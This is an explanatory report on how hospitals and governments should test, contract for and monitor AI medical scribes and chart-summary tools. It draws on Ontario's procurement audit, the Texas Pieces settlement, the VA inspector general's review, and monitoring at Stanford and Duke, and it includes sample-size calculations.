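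### The minister's reply and the doctors' objections

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that "doctors make any final decisions" on matters such as prescribing, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*. In Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, he adds that the errors occurred while the province was reviewing the AI scribes, which were "not actually in operational use with doctors".

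The tests involved no patients, but they were meant to predict what would happen in use, and the province later approved the same products. Doctors do check the notes, but the simulation with planted errors suggests that they miss many mistakes. OntarioMD advised doctors to review each note, but the scribes did not have to require doctors to confirm that they had done so.

Some doctors share the minister's view. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) quotes Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe for Alberta's public health service. Li points out that the tests took place in 2024 and says models have improved a good deal since. He is probably right, and the audit's counts shouldn't be read as current error rates. But if the products have changed that much, the scores that got them approved are also out of date. The C.D. Howe Institute's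 *Scaling Up* (2026) describes a June meeting where the Auditor General presented the findings and participants said these tools need regular re-evaluation because their accuracy can change over time.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, think the press focused on the wrong finding. In *If AI scribes were the test run*, a July 2026 commentary in Healthy Debate, they argue that Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' self-reporting was the more serious problem. Only nine of the 20 approved vendors had supplied independent security reports, and the evaluators accepted vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. Yet doctors had been assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy and data storage.

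An investigation published in June gives their argument some support. Vescera (2026), in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website*, found that the website of ADGScribe, an approved scribe, carried testimonials from doctors who appear not to exist. This is a reason not to take a vendor's statements on trust, though it is not evidence about the quality of the tool's notes.

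Raza and Spithoff are right about the order of importance. A hallucination in a test is useful if the buyer acts on it, whereas a buyer who relies on vendors' declarations may never learn that the tool hallucinates. The note test depended less on vendors' claims than any other part of the process, but even there the vendors operated the software unobserved.

Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health organisation, offered up to 10,000 primary-care clinicians a funded one-year licence for an AI scribe. An advisory group for the programme set the requirements and took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations, so closer checking is practical on a large scale. The C.D. Howe Institute reports results from the programme on clinicians' satisfaction and workload. About 90% found the tool valuable, but that doesn't show how accurate the notes were.

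### What an adequate test needs

The hospital should operate the tool itself, with the microphones, templates and connection to patient records that its staff will use. It should also keep the test cases secret from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the product to do well on them.

Some test cases should be ordinary consultations, in roughly the proportions the hospital sees, and others should be deliberately difficult. Scripts could include a telephone call in which no examination is possible, two drugs with similar names, an inaudible answer about allergies, a relative who answers for the patient, or a doctor who suggests a blood test and then decides against it. The cases should also include speakers with different accents, because a scribe that transcribes some accents less accurately will produce worse notes for some patients than for others. Ontario asked vendors only to describe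 how they controlled bias.

Results for ordinary and difficult cases need to stay separate. A test set full of difficult cases will overstate the everyday error rate, and one drawn from routine visits may not include problems such as a doubtful allergy.

Testers know exactly what was said in a scripted case, so they can list in advance the facts every acceptable note must contain. This makes omissions much easier to find. Real recordings are messier and therefore more realistic, but they require patients' consent, and somebody has to work out the correct answers afterwards. A hospital would do well to use both. For a chart summary tool, the equivalent is a set of real charts that clinicians have already read closely.

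The reviewers need a written definition of an error before they see any notes, since the standard of review alone can change the share of notes with an error from about a quarter to nearly all. The definition should specify, for instance, whether a scribe may turn "yesterday" into a date and whether a fact under the wrong heading counts as missing. The same people should review every product without knowing which vendor made it. If the hospital includes some notes written by its own doctors, it will also learn whether the AI's notes are worse than theirs.

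Grading errors by severity keeps a wrong drug from counting the same as a clumsy phrase. A buyer can't tell from Ontario's average accuracy score of 12 out of 20 whether the lost points were for dangerous errors or trivial ones.

Finally, before seeing the results, the hospital should state the limit at which it will refuse the product. For example, it might accept critical errors in no more than 5% of notes. After months of negotiation, a committee will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Ontario's evaluators noted that scribes had recorded the wrong drug, but no rule required a refusal.

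### How many cases are enough

Suppose a share *f* of a tool's notes contain a failure, and that failures in different notes are independent. The chance that a test of *n* notes finds none is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-f)^n$$

With two recordings, a tool that fails on 30% of notes has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of passing both. The table shows how the chance falls as the test gets larger.

| Notes with a failure in everyday use | 2 test notes | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
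|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% |

To rule out a failure rate of *f* with 95% confidence, a tool has to produce enough clean notes that a result this good would happen less than 5% of the time if the rate really were *f*:

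$$(1-f)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

For a rate of 1%, that takes 299 notes without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 470.

Testing a tool on two recordings can still prove that it makes mistakes, as it did in Ontario, where none of the 20 scribes passed both tests. If each scribe had failed on 30% of notes, about ten should have passed both. The recordings may have been harder than ordinary visits, the evaluators may have been strict, or the scribes may have failed on more than 30% of notes. Two consultations are too few to tell which explanation is right or to rank the vendors reliably.

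Demanding 300 perfect notes would be unrealistic if every minor slip counted, because all three scribes in the audit by Fox and colleagues would fail. The limit should apply to critical errors, and the test should allow for the few that a good tool will make by chance. A hospital could rule out a critical-error rate of 5% by requiring 59 notes with no critical errors, but a good tool with a true rate of 1% would pass that test only 55% of the time. If the hospital instead reviews 200 notes and allows up to four with critical errors, it still rules out 5% with the same confidence, and the good tool passes about 95% of the time.

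A hospital comparing two products needs roughly 290 notes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a tool that fails on 20% of notes and one that fails on 30%. It can use fewer if both tools process the same consultations.

The formulas also assume that each note comes from a different consultation. Running 30 recordings ten times each is a good way to learn how much the output varies, but the resulting 300 notes cover only 30 clinical situations. A tool that handles all of them well may still fail in others.

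A province can easily afford a test of this size, though it is expensive for one clinic. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per note, checking 300 notes from each of 20 vendors takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. Two reviewers per note would double that. Ontario could have spread the cost over every practice that buys from the list, and central purchasing is probably the best place to do this kind of testing.

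### Accuracy claims and the Texas settlement

Buyers who don't run their own test have to rely on vendors' claims. In their profiles in Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the official list of approved scribes, one vendor calls its product "one of the most accurate AI scribes available" and another promises notes "with high accuracy". Neither profile gives a figure or a method.

A precise accuracy figure can mislead hospitals more than a vague one. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024) states that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. The Texas Attorney General's investigation found that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate"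 and may have deceived hospitals about the product's safety.

The claim leaves unclear what the 100,000 refers to. If it refers to sentences and a summary has 30 of them, the same rate is 30 per 100,000 summaries. The claim also covers only "severe" errors, so there could be any number of errors that the company considers less serious.

Very few buyers could check such a figure. By the formula above, a buyer would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each summary would need around 25 years. An automated checker would be faster, but if it wrongly cleared even a small share of severe errors, it couldn't support a claim this strong.

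Under the settlement, Pieces must for five years either state what any accuracy figure in its marketing means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). It must also tell customers about the product's known limitations, the risk of harm from inaccurate output, and misuses that make errors more likely. The agreement permanently bars it from misrepresenting its products' accuracy or testing methods.

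Pieces denies any wrongdoing. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company stands by its hallucination rate and says the Attorney General's press release misrepresents the agreement, which includes no financial penalty. No court ruled on the dispute, and the case did not establish the tool's true hallucination rate.

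The settlement shows that a state can use ordinary consumer protection law against accuracy claims, even for software that no medical regulator has reviewed. It binds only one company and doesn't prove that the product was unsafe. The state acted after the hospitals had installed the product, but any hospital can ask for the same disclosures before it buys. A vendor that can't define its own error rate has probably not measured it carefully.

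### What to put in the contract

Test results apply only to the version tested, so the contract has to cover later changes to the tool. It needs to define "update" broadly enough to include a different language model, speech recogniser or set of built-in instructions. These changes can affect the notes more than a new release with new buttons, which may be all the vendor thinks of as an update. A reasonable clause would give the hospital a few weeks' notice, access to the new version for testing, and the right to keep the old version for a while if the new one does worse. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, with notice afterwards.

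Each note should also identify the model version used to generate it. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026) recommends that hospitals check whether AI-generated text keeps a model identifier and version for as long as they keep the record. If a hospital discovers that an update made the tool omit allergies for three weeks, it can then find the affected notes without searching all of them.

Each hospital sees only its own errors, so a contract can require the vendor to pass on serious errors reported by other customers. The vendor should also provide the number of notes its product wrote in the same period, so the hospital can judge how common those errors are. The hospital also needs the unedited drafts and their transcripts, because clinicians' corrections make it impossible to tell from the signed notes alone how often the tool was wrong.

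These rights do little unless the hospital can act on a bad result. The simplest way to ensure that is to write the limit from the purchase test into the contract. If a retest exceeds the limit, the hospital can suspend the tool without paying for it during the suspension, and end the contract if the vendor doesn't fix the problem by an agreed date.

A small clinic will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but a large buyer has more power. In Ontario, vendors could lose up to 53 points for asking to change the province's contract, more than twice what they could lose for inaccurate notes. This penalty is an effective way to impose good terms, provided the contract contains them. Supply Ontario says that its current scribe contracts require an independent security report every year. A yearly test of the notes would be a natural addition.

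### Features that arrive inside existing software

None of this happens when a hospital gets a tool without a separate purchase. An AI summary tool may come in an upgrade to its existing record software, at no extra cost. According to Idem Labs, the record software supplier athenahealth distributes AI features through routine updates, and its competitor Meditech includes them in the subscription. Epic includes several in its standard contracts, and staff use its chart summary feature more than 16 million times a month.

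Idem Labs estimates that 70% to 80% of AI deployments in US hospitals start this way. The figure comes from the firm's own analysis of other organisations' surveys, and the firm has an interest in a high number because it sells audits of these features. Its term "default activations" is also a little misleading, since by its own account hospitals turn on Epic's features through a process of configuration and governance. But the decision to turn one on can look like a change to a software setting, so the hospital may skip the testing and legal review it would require of a new supplier.

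The firm proposes an "activation gate", a required approval before any new AI feature goes live. The vendor would first explain in writing how the feature works and how it was evaluated. Clinicians from the first specialty to use it would review it, the governance committee would sign off, and the hospital would decide in advance how to retire it if monitoring finds problems. The idea is sensible whoever proposes it, but a committee that approves features on the vendor's disclosure alone would repeat Ontario's mistake. The gate should include the same test as a purchase, with the same written limit.

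To apply it, the hospital has to know what is already running. Idem Labs suggests listing every summary feature with its version, the date it went live, who decided to activate it, which departments use it and how often. It expects most hospitals to find features that their committee never formally reviewed.

An inventory of the record software will still miss tools that staff bring in themselves. In September 2024, an unapproved AI transcription tool that a former staff member had used recorded a meeting at an Ontario hospital in which staff discussed patients. It then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The incident was a privacy breach, not a hallucination, but an unapproved tool's accuracy is also untested.

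A built-in feature is in one respect easier to test than a new product, because the hospital already has the software and the charts. It can generate summaries of past stays while the feature is still hidden from clinicians. Epic also offers free software that helps hospitals run their own validation. Idem Labs complains that this leaves the work to the customer, but it also lets the hospital choose the cases. The Mount Sinai researchers used an automated checker on hundreds of summaries from Epic's tool, and a hospital with fewer resources could start with 59 charts and one department.

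## Finding errors after a tool is in use

Even careful testing covers only a small part of what a tool will write, so a hospital also has to look for errors while staff are using it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, was piloting an AI scribe under safeguards that included monitoring. It had no such safeguards for two chat tools that clinicians were using for much the same work, according to *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, a June 2026 report from the department's independent Office of Inspector General.

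### The Veterans Affairs review

The two tools are VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Both are general-purpose chat tools, but VA lets staff enter patient information into them. A clinician pastes in clinical details, adds a prompt, and can copy the answer into the patient's record.

VA has no means of measuring how often clinicians do this. The best indication came from an app two staff members had built for sharing prompts. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 were for producing summaries and six were for other tasks. Note-writing was therefore a common reason to share a prompt, but the figures don't show what proportion of all use is clinical, because staff chose which prompts to share and some prompts may have been used far more than others.

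VA did not vet or test the shared prompts. The inspectors used Copilot Chat in their own review to go through interview transcripts and documents, but they used prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, and they checked the output against the sources.

The inspectors interviewed leaders and read documents but did not measure errors in the chat tools' notes. They cited the study by Asgari and colleagues for error rates. Their review is therefore good evidence that oversight was missing, but it does not show how many errors the tools made or whether any patient was harmed.

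### Classifying the use instead of the product

A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for US federal agencies, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on health and safety, among other things. Agencies must presume that AI used as a principal basis for diagnosis or treatment is high-impact. They have to test high-impact AI before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its users, provide human oversight, offer a way to appeal and collect feedback. Agencies must stop any use that doesn't comply, although small, short pilots can be exempt.

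VA classed its scribe as high-impact but not its chat tools, VA GPT and Copilot Chat, so the requirements for high-impact AI did not apply to them. Yet a clinician could paste a visit transcript into VA GPT and get a similar note. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that VA gave the label to most of the AI uses in its 2025 inventory, 215 of 367.

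VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used the results. The comparison has some merit, since in both cases a professional asks a question and decides whether to rely on the answer. The inspectors replied that a search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chat tool transforms its sources into new text, such as an entry in a patient's record. Their reply is convincing because a reader can judge a web page by who wrote it, but a drafted note has no author until a clinician signs it. During the review, neither chat tool could even search the web, though VA has since enabled this in Copilot Chat.

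A better defence would be that a note is not a "principal basis" for a decision, because the doctor has usually decided on the treatment before the note exists. OMB accepts that AI can play a part in medical care without meeting the definition of high-impact AI. But the next doctor may rely on the note, and the same defence would have exempted the scribe. A VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions, but under the memorandum AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

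The inconsistency would disappear if VA classified each use instead of each product. A chat tool needs little oversight when it drafts a meeting agenda, but it needs the same safeguards as an AI scribe when it drafts a visit note. A hospital could list the clinical uses it permits and set the same tests for every tool used for each one. The list would be hard to enforce because an open chat box accepts any request, so the hospital would have to review what staff ask.

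### The case for quick access

One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to avoid unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This fairly reflects part of the OMB memorandum, which directs agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back innovation. Slow approval also creates risk, because some clinicians who have to wait a year for an approved tool may paste patient information into a public chatbot, where the hospital cannot protect the data or check the output.

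However, the memorandum gives responsibility for risk to "trained and accountable agency officials" rather than to every user, and it also requires the safeguards for high-impact uses. A clinician can correct a note but can't know that 40 colleagues corrected the same mistake that week. Only someone who sees many notes can spot the pattern. Hospitals can look for these patterns without delaying access, because they can start collecting a tool's output on the day they release it.

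### Why incident reports showed nothing

VA staff report medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which the department shares with the military health service. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

Suppose a chat tool drafts a note that leaves out a penicillin allergy, and weeks later another doctor prescribes penicillin. The nurse who treats the reaction will probably report a medication error. The reporting form has no category for AI, and VA does not label AI-written text, so neither the nurse nor an investigator has any reason to suspect a chat tool. The AI lead at VA's patient safety centre confirmed that managers may file such an event under the patient's outcome, and called the problem "very tricky".

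The number of reports that mention AI depends on the number of AI errors (*E*), the share of those errors that staff notice (*d*), the share of noticed errors that they report (*r*), and the share of those reports that name AI as a possible cause (*a*).

$$\text{expected reports naming AI} = E \times d \times r \times a$$

If there were 1,000 errors in a year, and staff noticed half, reported a tenth of those and named AI in one report out of 50, the expected number of reports naming AI would be one. The chance of a year with no such report would be about 37%. These numbers are invented, but they show why finding no such reports is weak evidence of safety when staff rarely name AI in the reports they file.

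In 2025 the patient safety centre asked the military health service to add AI to the form's list of causes, but got no formal decision. The centre had little influence over the chat tools because VA's AI leaders had introduced them without coordinating with it. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier memorandum, warned in January 2026 that VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

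Other reporting systems can also miss AI's role in an incident. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, searched Pennsylvania's database of incident reports for events involving AI. The state's Patient Safety Authority (2025) says very few reports described AI as a cause, but that the true number could be higher because people may not mention AI or the product's name.

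In Britain, the MHRA received only five reports about AI scribes in 12 months through its Yellow Card scheme, according to HSJ, a publication for health service managers. Experts told HSJ that many providers don't know about the scheme or are too busy to use it. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reports that HSSIB also found signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are not yet mature.

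Adding an AI category to the incident report form is a sensible start. US doctors can already get credit under a Medicare quality programme for adding a field for events attributable to AI, including near misses, according to the text reproduced in MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*. But the definition in that text covers any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions, so reports about conventional drug alerts could end up in the same field as hallucinations. The category also won't help if the person filling in the form can't tell that AI wrote the note, so hospitals need to label AI-written notes as well.

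### What the inspectors recommended

| Recommendation | VA's response |
|---|---|
| Review how staff use the chat tools, and define permitted clinical uses, oversight and ways to reduce risk | Agrees in principle; a working group will write guidance on testing, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse |
| Evaluate whether to apply safeguards like the scribe's to the chat tools | Agrees; the guidance will require quality checks before and during clinical use |
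| Include AI risks in patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events | Agrees; the patient safety centre has supplied educational material and is leading an update of the reporting systems |

VA aims to implement all three recommendations by April 2027. The January memorandum had already led to some changes, including a seat for the patient safety centre on an AI subcommittee and a plan to add an AI category to the reporting form. John Bartrum, the under secretary for health who signed the response in May, had resigned by 8 July (Edwards, 2026, *VA Names Lee Payne Acting Under Secretary for Health*). In July, VA OIG still listed all three as open.

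No recommendation explicitly covers labeling AI-written text, although the inspectors identified the lack of labels as a reason VA couldn't trace errors. VA's plan mentions "transparency mechanisms", which could include labels. Without labels, the new category will depend on staff correctly guessing which notes AI wrote.

### Stanford's ChatEHR

Stanford Health Care planned for monitoring when it built ChatEHR, which lets language models use a patient's whole record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using ChatEHR. An automation runs a fixed prompt on fixed types of data, for example to identify patients who may be suitable for hospice care. The open chat lets a clinician type any question about a patient.

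An automation always does the same task, so Stanford can test it against known answers. The team assembles a set of patient records with clinician-approved answers for each automation, and reruns the set whenever a language model changes or its supplier retires it. The team also periodically extracts some of the records again to check whether a change elsewhere in the hospital's software has altered what the model receives.

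Clinicians can mark whether they agree with an automation's results, and the team adds this feedback to the test set. For the hospice automation, 81% of the feedback was positive. The figure covers only patients the automation flagged, so it can't measure how many suitable patients the automation missed.

Stanford logs every session of the open chat, because it can't predict what staff will ask and so can't prepare a full set of answers. Each log includes the question, the answer, the parts of the record the clinician selected, the response time and any thumbs up or down. Software then sorts the questions by task. Summaries were the most common task, at 30% of queries, so the team measured errors in those.

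The chat opened to about 7,000 clinicians on 9 September 2025, and by 1 December they had held 16,427 conversations. The team's 10% sample of these contained 719 summaries, and an LLM judge compared each summary with the record.

| Average per summary | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with no basis in the record | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Statements that contradicted the record | 1.75 | 1.60 |
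| Total | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with no more than one such statement | 44% | 50% |

Shah and colleagues call the first row hallucinations and the second inaccuracies, but both are hallucinations in the wider sense of unsupported statements. The judge did not count omissions. The slight improvement after launch may just reflect different users and patients. A manual review during the pilot found that the errors were mostly events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person and misunderstandings of the overall care plan.

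Stanford would have learned much less from user feedback alone, because only about 5% of users gave any and two thirds of it was positive. Shah and colleagues warn that users may check the tool's output less as they get used to it, and suggest tracking how often they open the source documents. A drop would be a useful early sign of automation bias.

### Duke's Scout

Duke Health built a similar tool, Scout, which links each claim in its answers to the source in the record. Gao, Balu and colleagues report in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* that 20 staff completed set tasks 38% faster with it, and that senior doctors judged the results about as accurate as those produced without it. In a separate pilot from late September to the end of December 2025, about 200 people sent Scout 6,641 queries but rated only 4.2% of the answers.

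The researchers ran an LLM judge on 70 outputs from the trial tasks, not on the pilot queries. It flagged 51 errors, including 27 unsupported statements and 24 contradictions. They then manually checked every claim for five of the patients.

| | Claims the judge passed | Claims the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the chart | 170 | 11 |
| Not supported | 0 | 6 |

Nearly two thirds of the flagged claims were false alarms. In some cases the judge missed evidence that Scout had correctly cited, and in others it flagged a fair paraphrase. Of the six unsupported claims, two were true but lacked a proper citation. The real errors included outdated information that later notes contradicted and symptoms in the wrong part of a list.

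The judge would have overstated the error rate, since it flagged 9% of the 187 claims and only 3% were unsupported. It was still a useful filter, because a reviewer could have found all six unsupported claims by reading 17 instead of 187. But five patients are too few to rely on this result. A judge that normally catches only 60% of errors would still catch all six about 5% of the time.

The result also makes Stanford's figures less certain, because both hospitals adapted their judges from VeriFact. If the same share of Stanford's flags were false alarms, the 2.33 errors per summary would fall to about 0.8. Stanford used a different model as its judge, so its share of false alarms could be higher or lower, and only checking the flags by hand could determine it.

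Few other hospitals have published experience of using judges this way. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found 49 studies, only one of which described a judge in routine use. It also warns that a judge with a similar design and training data to the model it checks may share that model's blind spots, so the two could agree and both be wrong. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), which combines human reviewers with a judge in a live system, considers cases where the judge is less accurate than the tool. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends using judges to select cases for clinicians to review, which fits the Scout results well.

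### A monitoring loop

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (November 2026) argues that waiting for complaints or serious incidents is unlikely to be enough for generative AI, and that the results of monitoring should influence the next version of the tool. A hospital could do this in nine steps.

1. **Label.** The software marks AI-drafted text with the tool and model version, and the mark stays when someone copies the text. Staff add the mark themselves when they paste text from a chat tool.
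2. **Log.** The hospital keeps the prompt, the source, the draft and the signed version for a fixed period.
3. **Sample.** Each month it selects some outputs at random to estimate the error rate, and others from difficult cases to find problems sooner.
4. **Review.** An LLM judge screens the sample. People check what it flags and some of what it passes, and look for omissions themselves.
5. **Grade.** Reviewers grade each error by severity, using the same written standard every month.
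6. **Report.** Serious errors and near misses go to the vendor and into the incident system under an AI category. The hospital can also share them through blinded reporting, as the Joint Commission recommends.
7. **Correct the record.** Someone amends the note, looks for letters and later notes that repeat the error, and tells the patient and anyone who may have acted on it.
8. **Retest.** After every change to the model, the prompt or the data it receives, the hospital reruns a fixed set of cases.
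9. **Withdraw.** If serious errors exceed a limit set in advance, a named person switches the tool off.

Text from a scribe is easier to label than text from a chat tool, because a scribe usually sends its draft straight to the record. With a chat tool, the clinician may have to remember to add the label. A label also doesn't show how much of the text the clinician rewrote, so the hospital needs to log the original draft too.

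Small samples can give false reassurance or false alarms. Suppose a hospital reviews 30 notes a month and normally finds serious errors in 5% of them. It would find three or more faulty notes in about 19% of months even if nothing had changed. If the true rate doubled to 10%, it would find three or more in only 59% of months. One bad month is therefore a reason to review more notes before concluding that the tool has got worse.

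To turn a judge's flags into an error rate, reviewers also have to check some of the claims it passed. Let *f* be the share of claims that the judge flags, *p* the share of flagged claims that reviewers confirm as wrong, and *m* the share of passed claims that they find to be wrong. The error rate is then

$$fp + (1-f)m$$

For the five Scout patients, the overall error rate is 0.091 × 0.353 + 0.909 × 0, or about 3%. If 2% of the passed claims had been wrong, it would have been 5%. A hospital that checks only the flagged claims is assuming that none of the passed claims are wrong (*m* = 0).

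Errors in the record need correcting because other people and tools may copy them. Evidence on how this happens is weak. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* suggests ways small inaccuracies become embedded in the record, but it relies on unverifiable Reddit posts by clinicians.

Retesting can work with fewer cases than monthly sampling, because the same cases go through the old and new versions. Suppose a hospital reruns 100 cases after an update, and nine results change, eight for the worse and one for the better. If the update made no real difference, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least eight out of nine getting worse would then be

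$$\frac{9+1}{2^9} = \frac{10}{512} \approx 2\%$$

so the hospital would have good reason to suspect the update. Because the output varies between runs, it should repeat the changed cases before drawing a conclusion. It should also add new cases from time to time, or the test will cover only last year's problems. Duke uses the outputs that its reviewers checked by hand as the start of such a set. For federal agencies, OMB's impact assessments for high-impact AI must include plans for reassessment after significant modifications.

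Deciding to withdraw a tool is much easier if the hospital has already agreed who will make the decision. In *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) explain that Stanford's monitoring plans for both generative AI and predictive models specify who must respond to a change and how. Clinicians also need to be able to work without the tool, so a hospital that has used the time saved to book more patients may find it hard to switch the tool off.

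### Evidence and cost for a small hospital

| Step | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label | VA could not trace AI-written notes without labels; little evidence yet on how well labels work | Low if the vendor builds it in |
| Log | Routine at Stanford | Storage, privacy work and access to the vendor's data |
| Sample and review | Found errors at Stanford; Duke's check by hand shows that the judge needs people | About 5 hours a month for 30 notes |
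| Grade | Separates serious errors from trivial ones, though graders disagree | Part of the review |
| Report | Systems without an AI category found few cases or none; no results yet from VA's planned category | A new field and staff training |
| Correct the record | Mostly individual cases | Staff time for each error |
| Retest | Routine for Stanford's automations; no published count of the faulty updates it has caught | About 17 hours for 100 cases |
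| Withdraw | Part of Stanford's plans; little evidence on what limit to set | Slower work while the tool is off |

These hours are based on one reviewer spending ten minutes on each note. At $120 an hour, Shah and colleagues' figure for a California physician's time, reviewing 30 notes a month would cost $7,200 a year and four retests about $8,000. That is roughly $15,000 for one tool, before the hospital pays for a second reviewer, software or technical help. The language models are comparatively cheap. Stanford spends about $1,500 a month on them for the open chat, not including the staff who built and monitor the system.

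The shortage of skilled staff is the harder problem. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) says that most health systems don't yet have the people or money for comprehensive monitoring. It reports that some organisations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. But a small hospital may not employ a data scientist. Cost is a concern even at Stanford, whose chief data scientist, Nigam Shah, asked in Scientific American in 2025 whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

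A small hospital can still do some of this monitoring. *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the University of California, San Francisco chose a short list of feasible measures for its AI scribe, giving priority to safety, fairness and effects on workflow. The easiest useful start is probably to turn on labels, add AI to the incident form and review 30 notes a month, half chosen at random and half from difficult visits. Several hospitals with the same scribe could share a set of test cases and divide the retesting between them, though each would still have to check its own templates and connections to the record. National bodies could also help. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* includes guidance on evaluation and monitoring among the support planned for 2026 and 2027.
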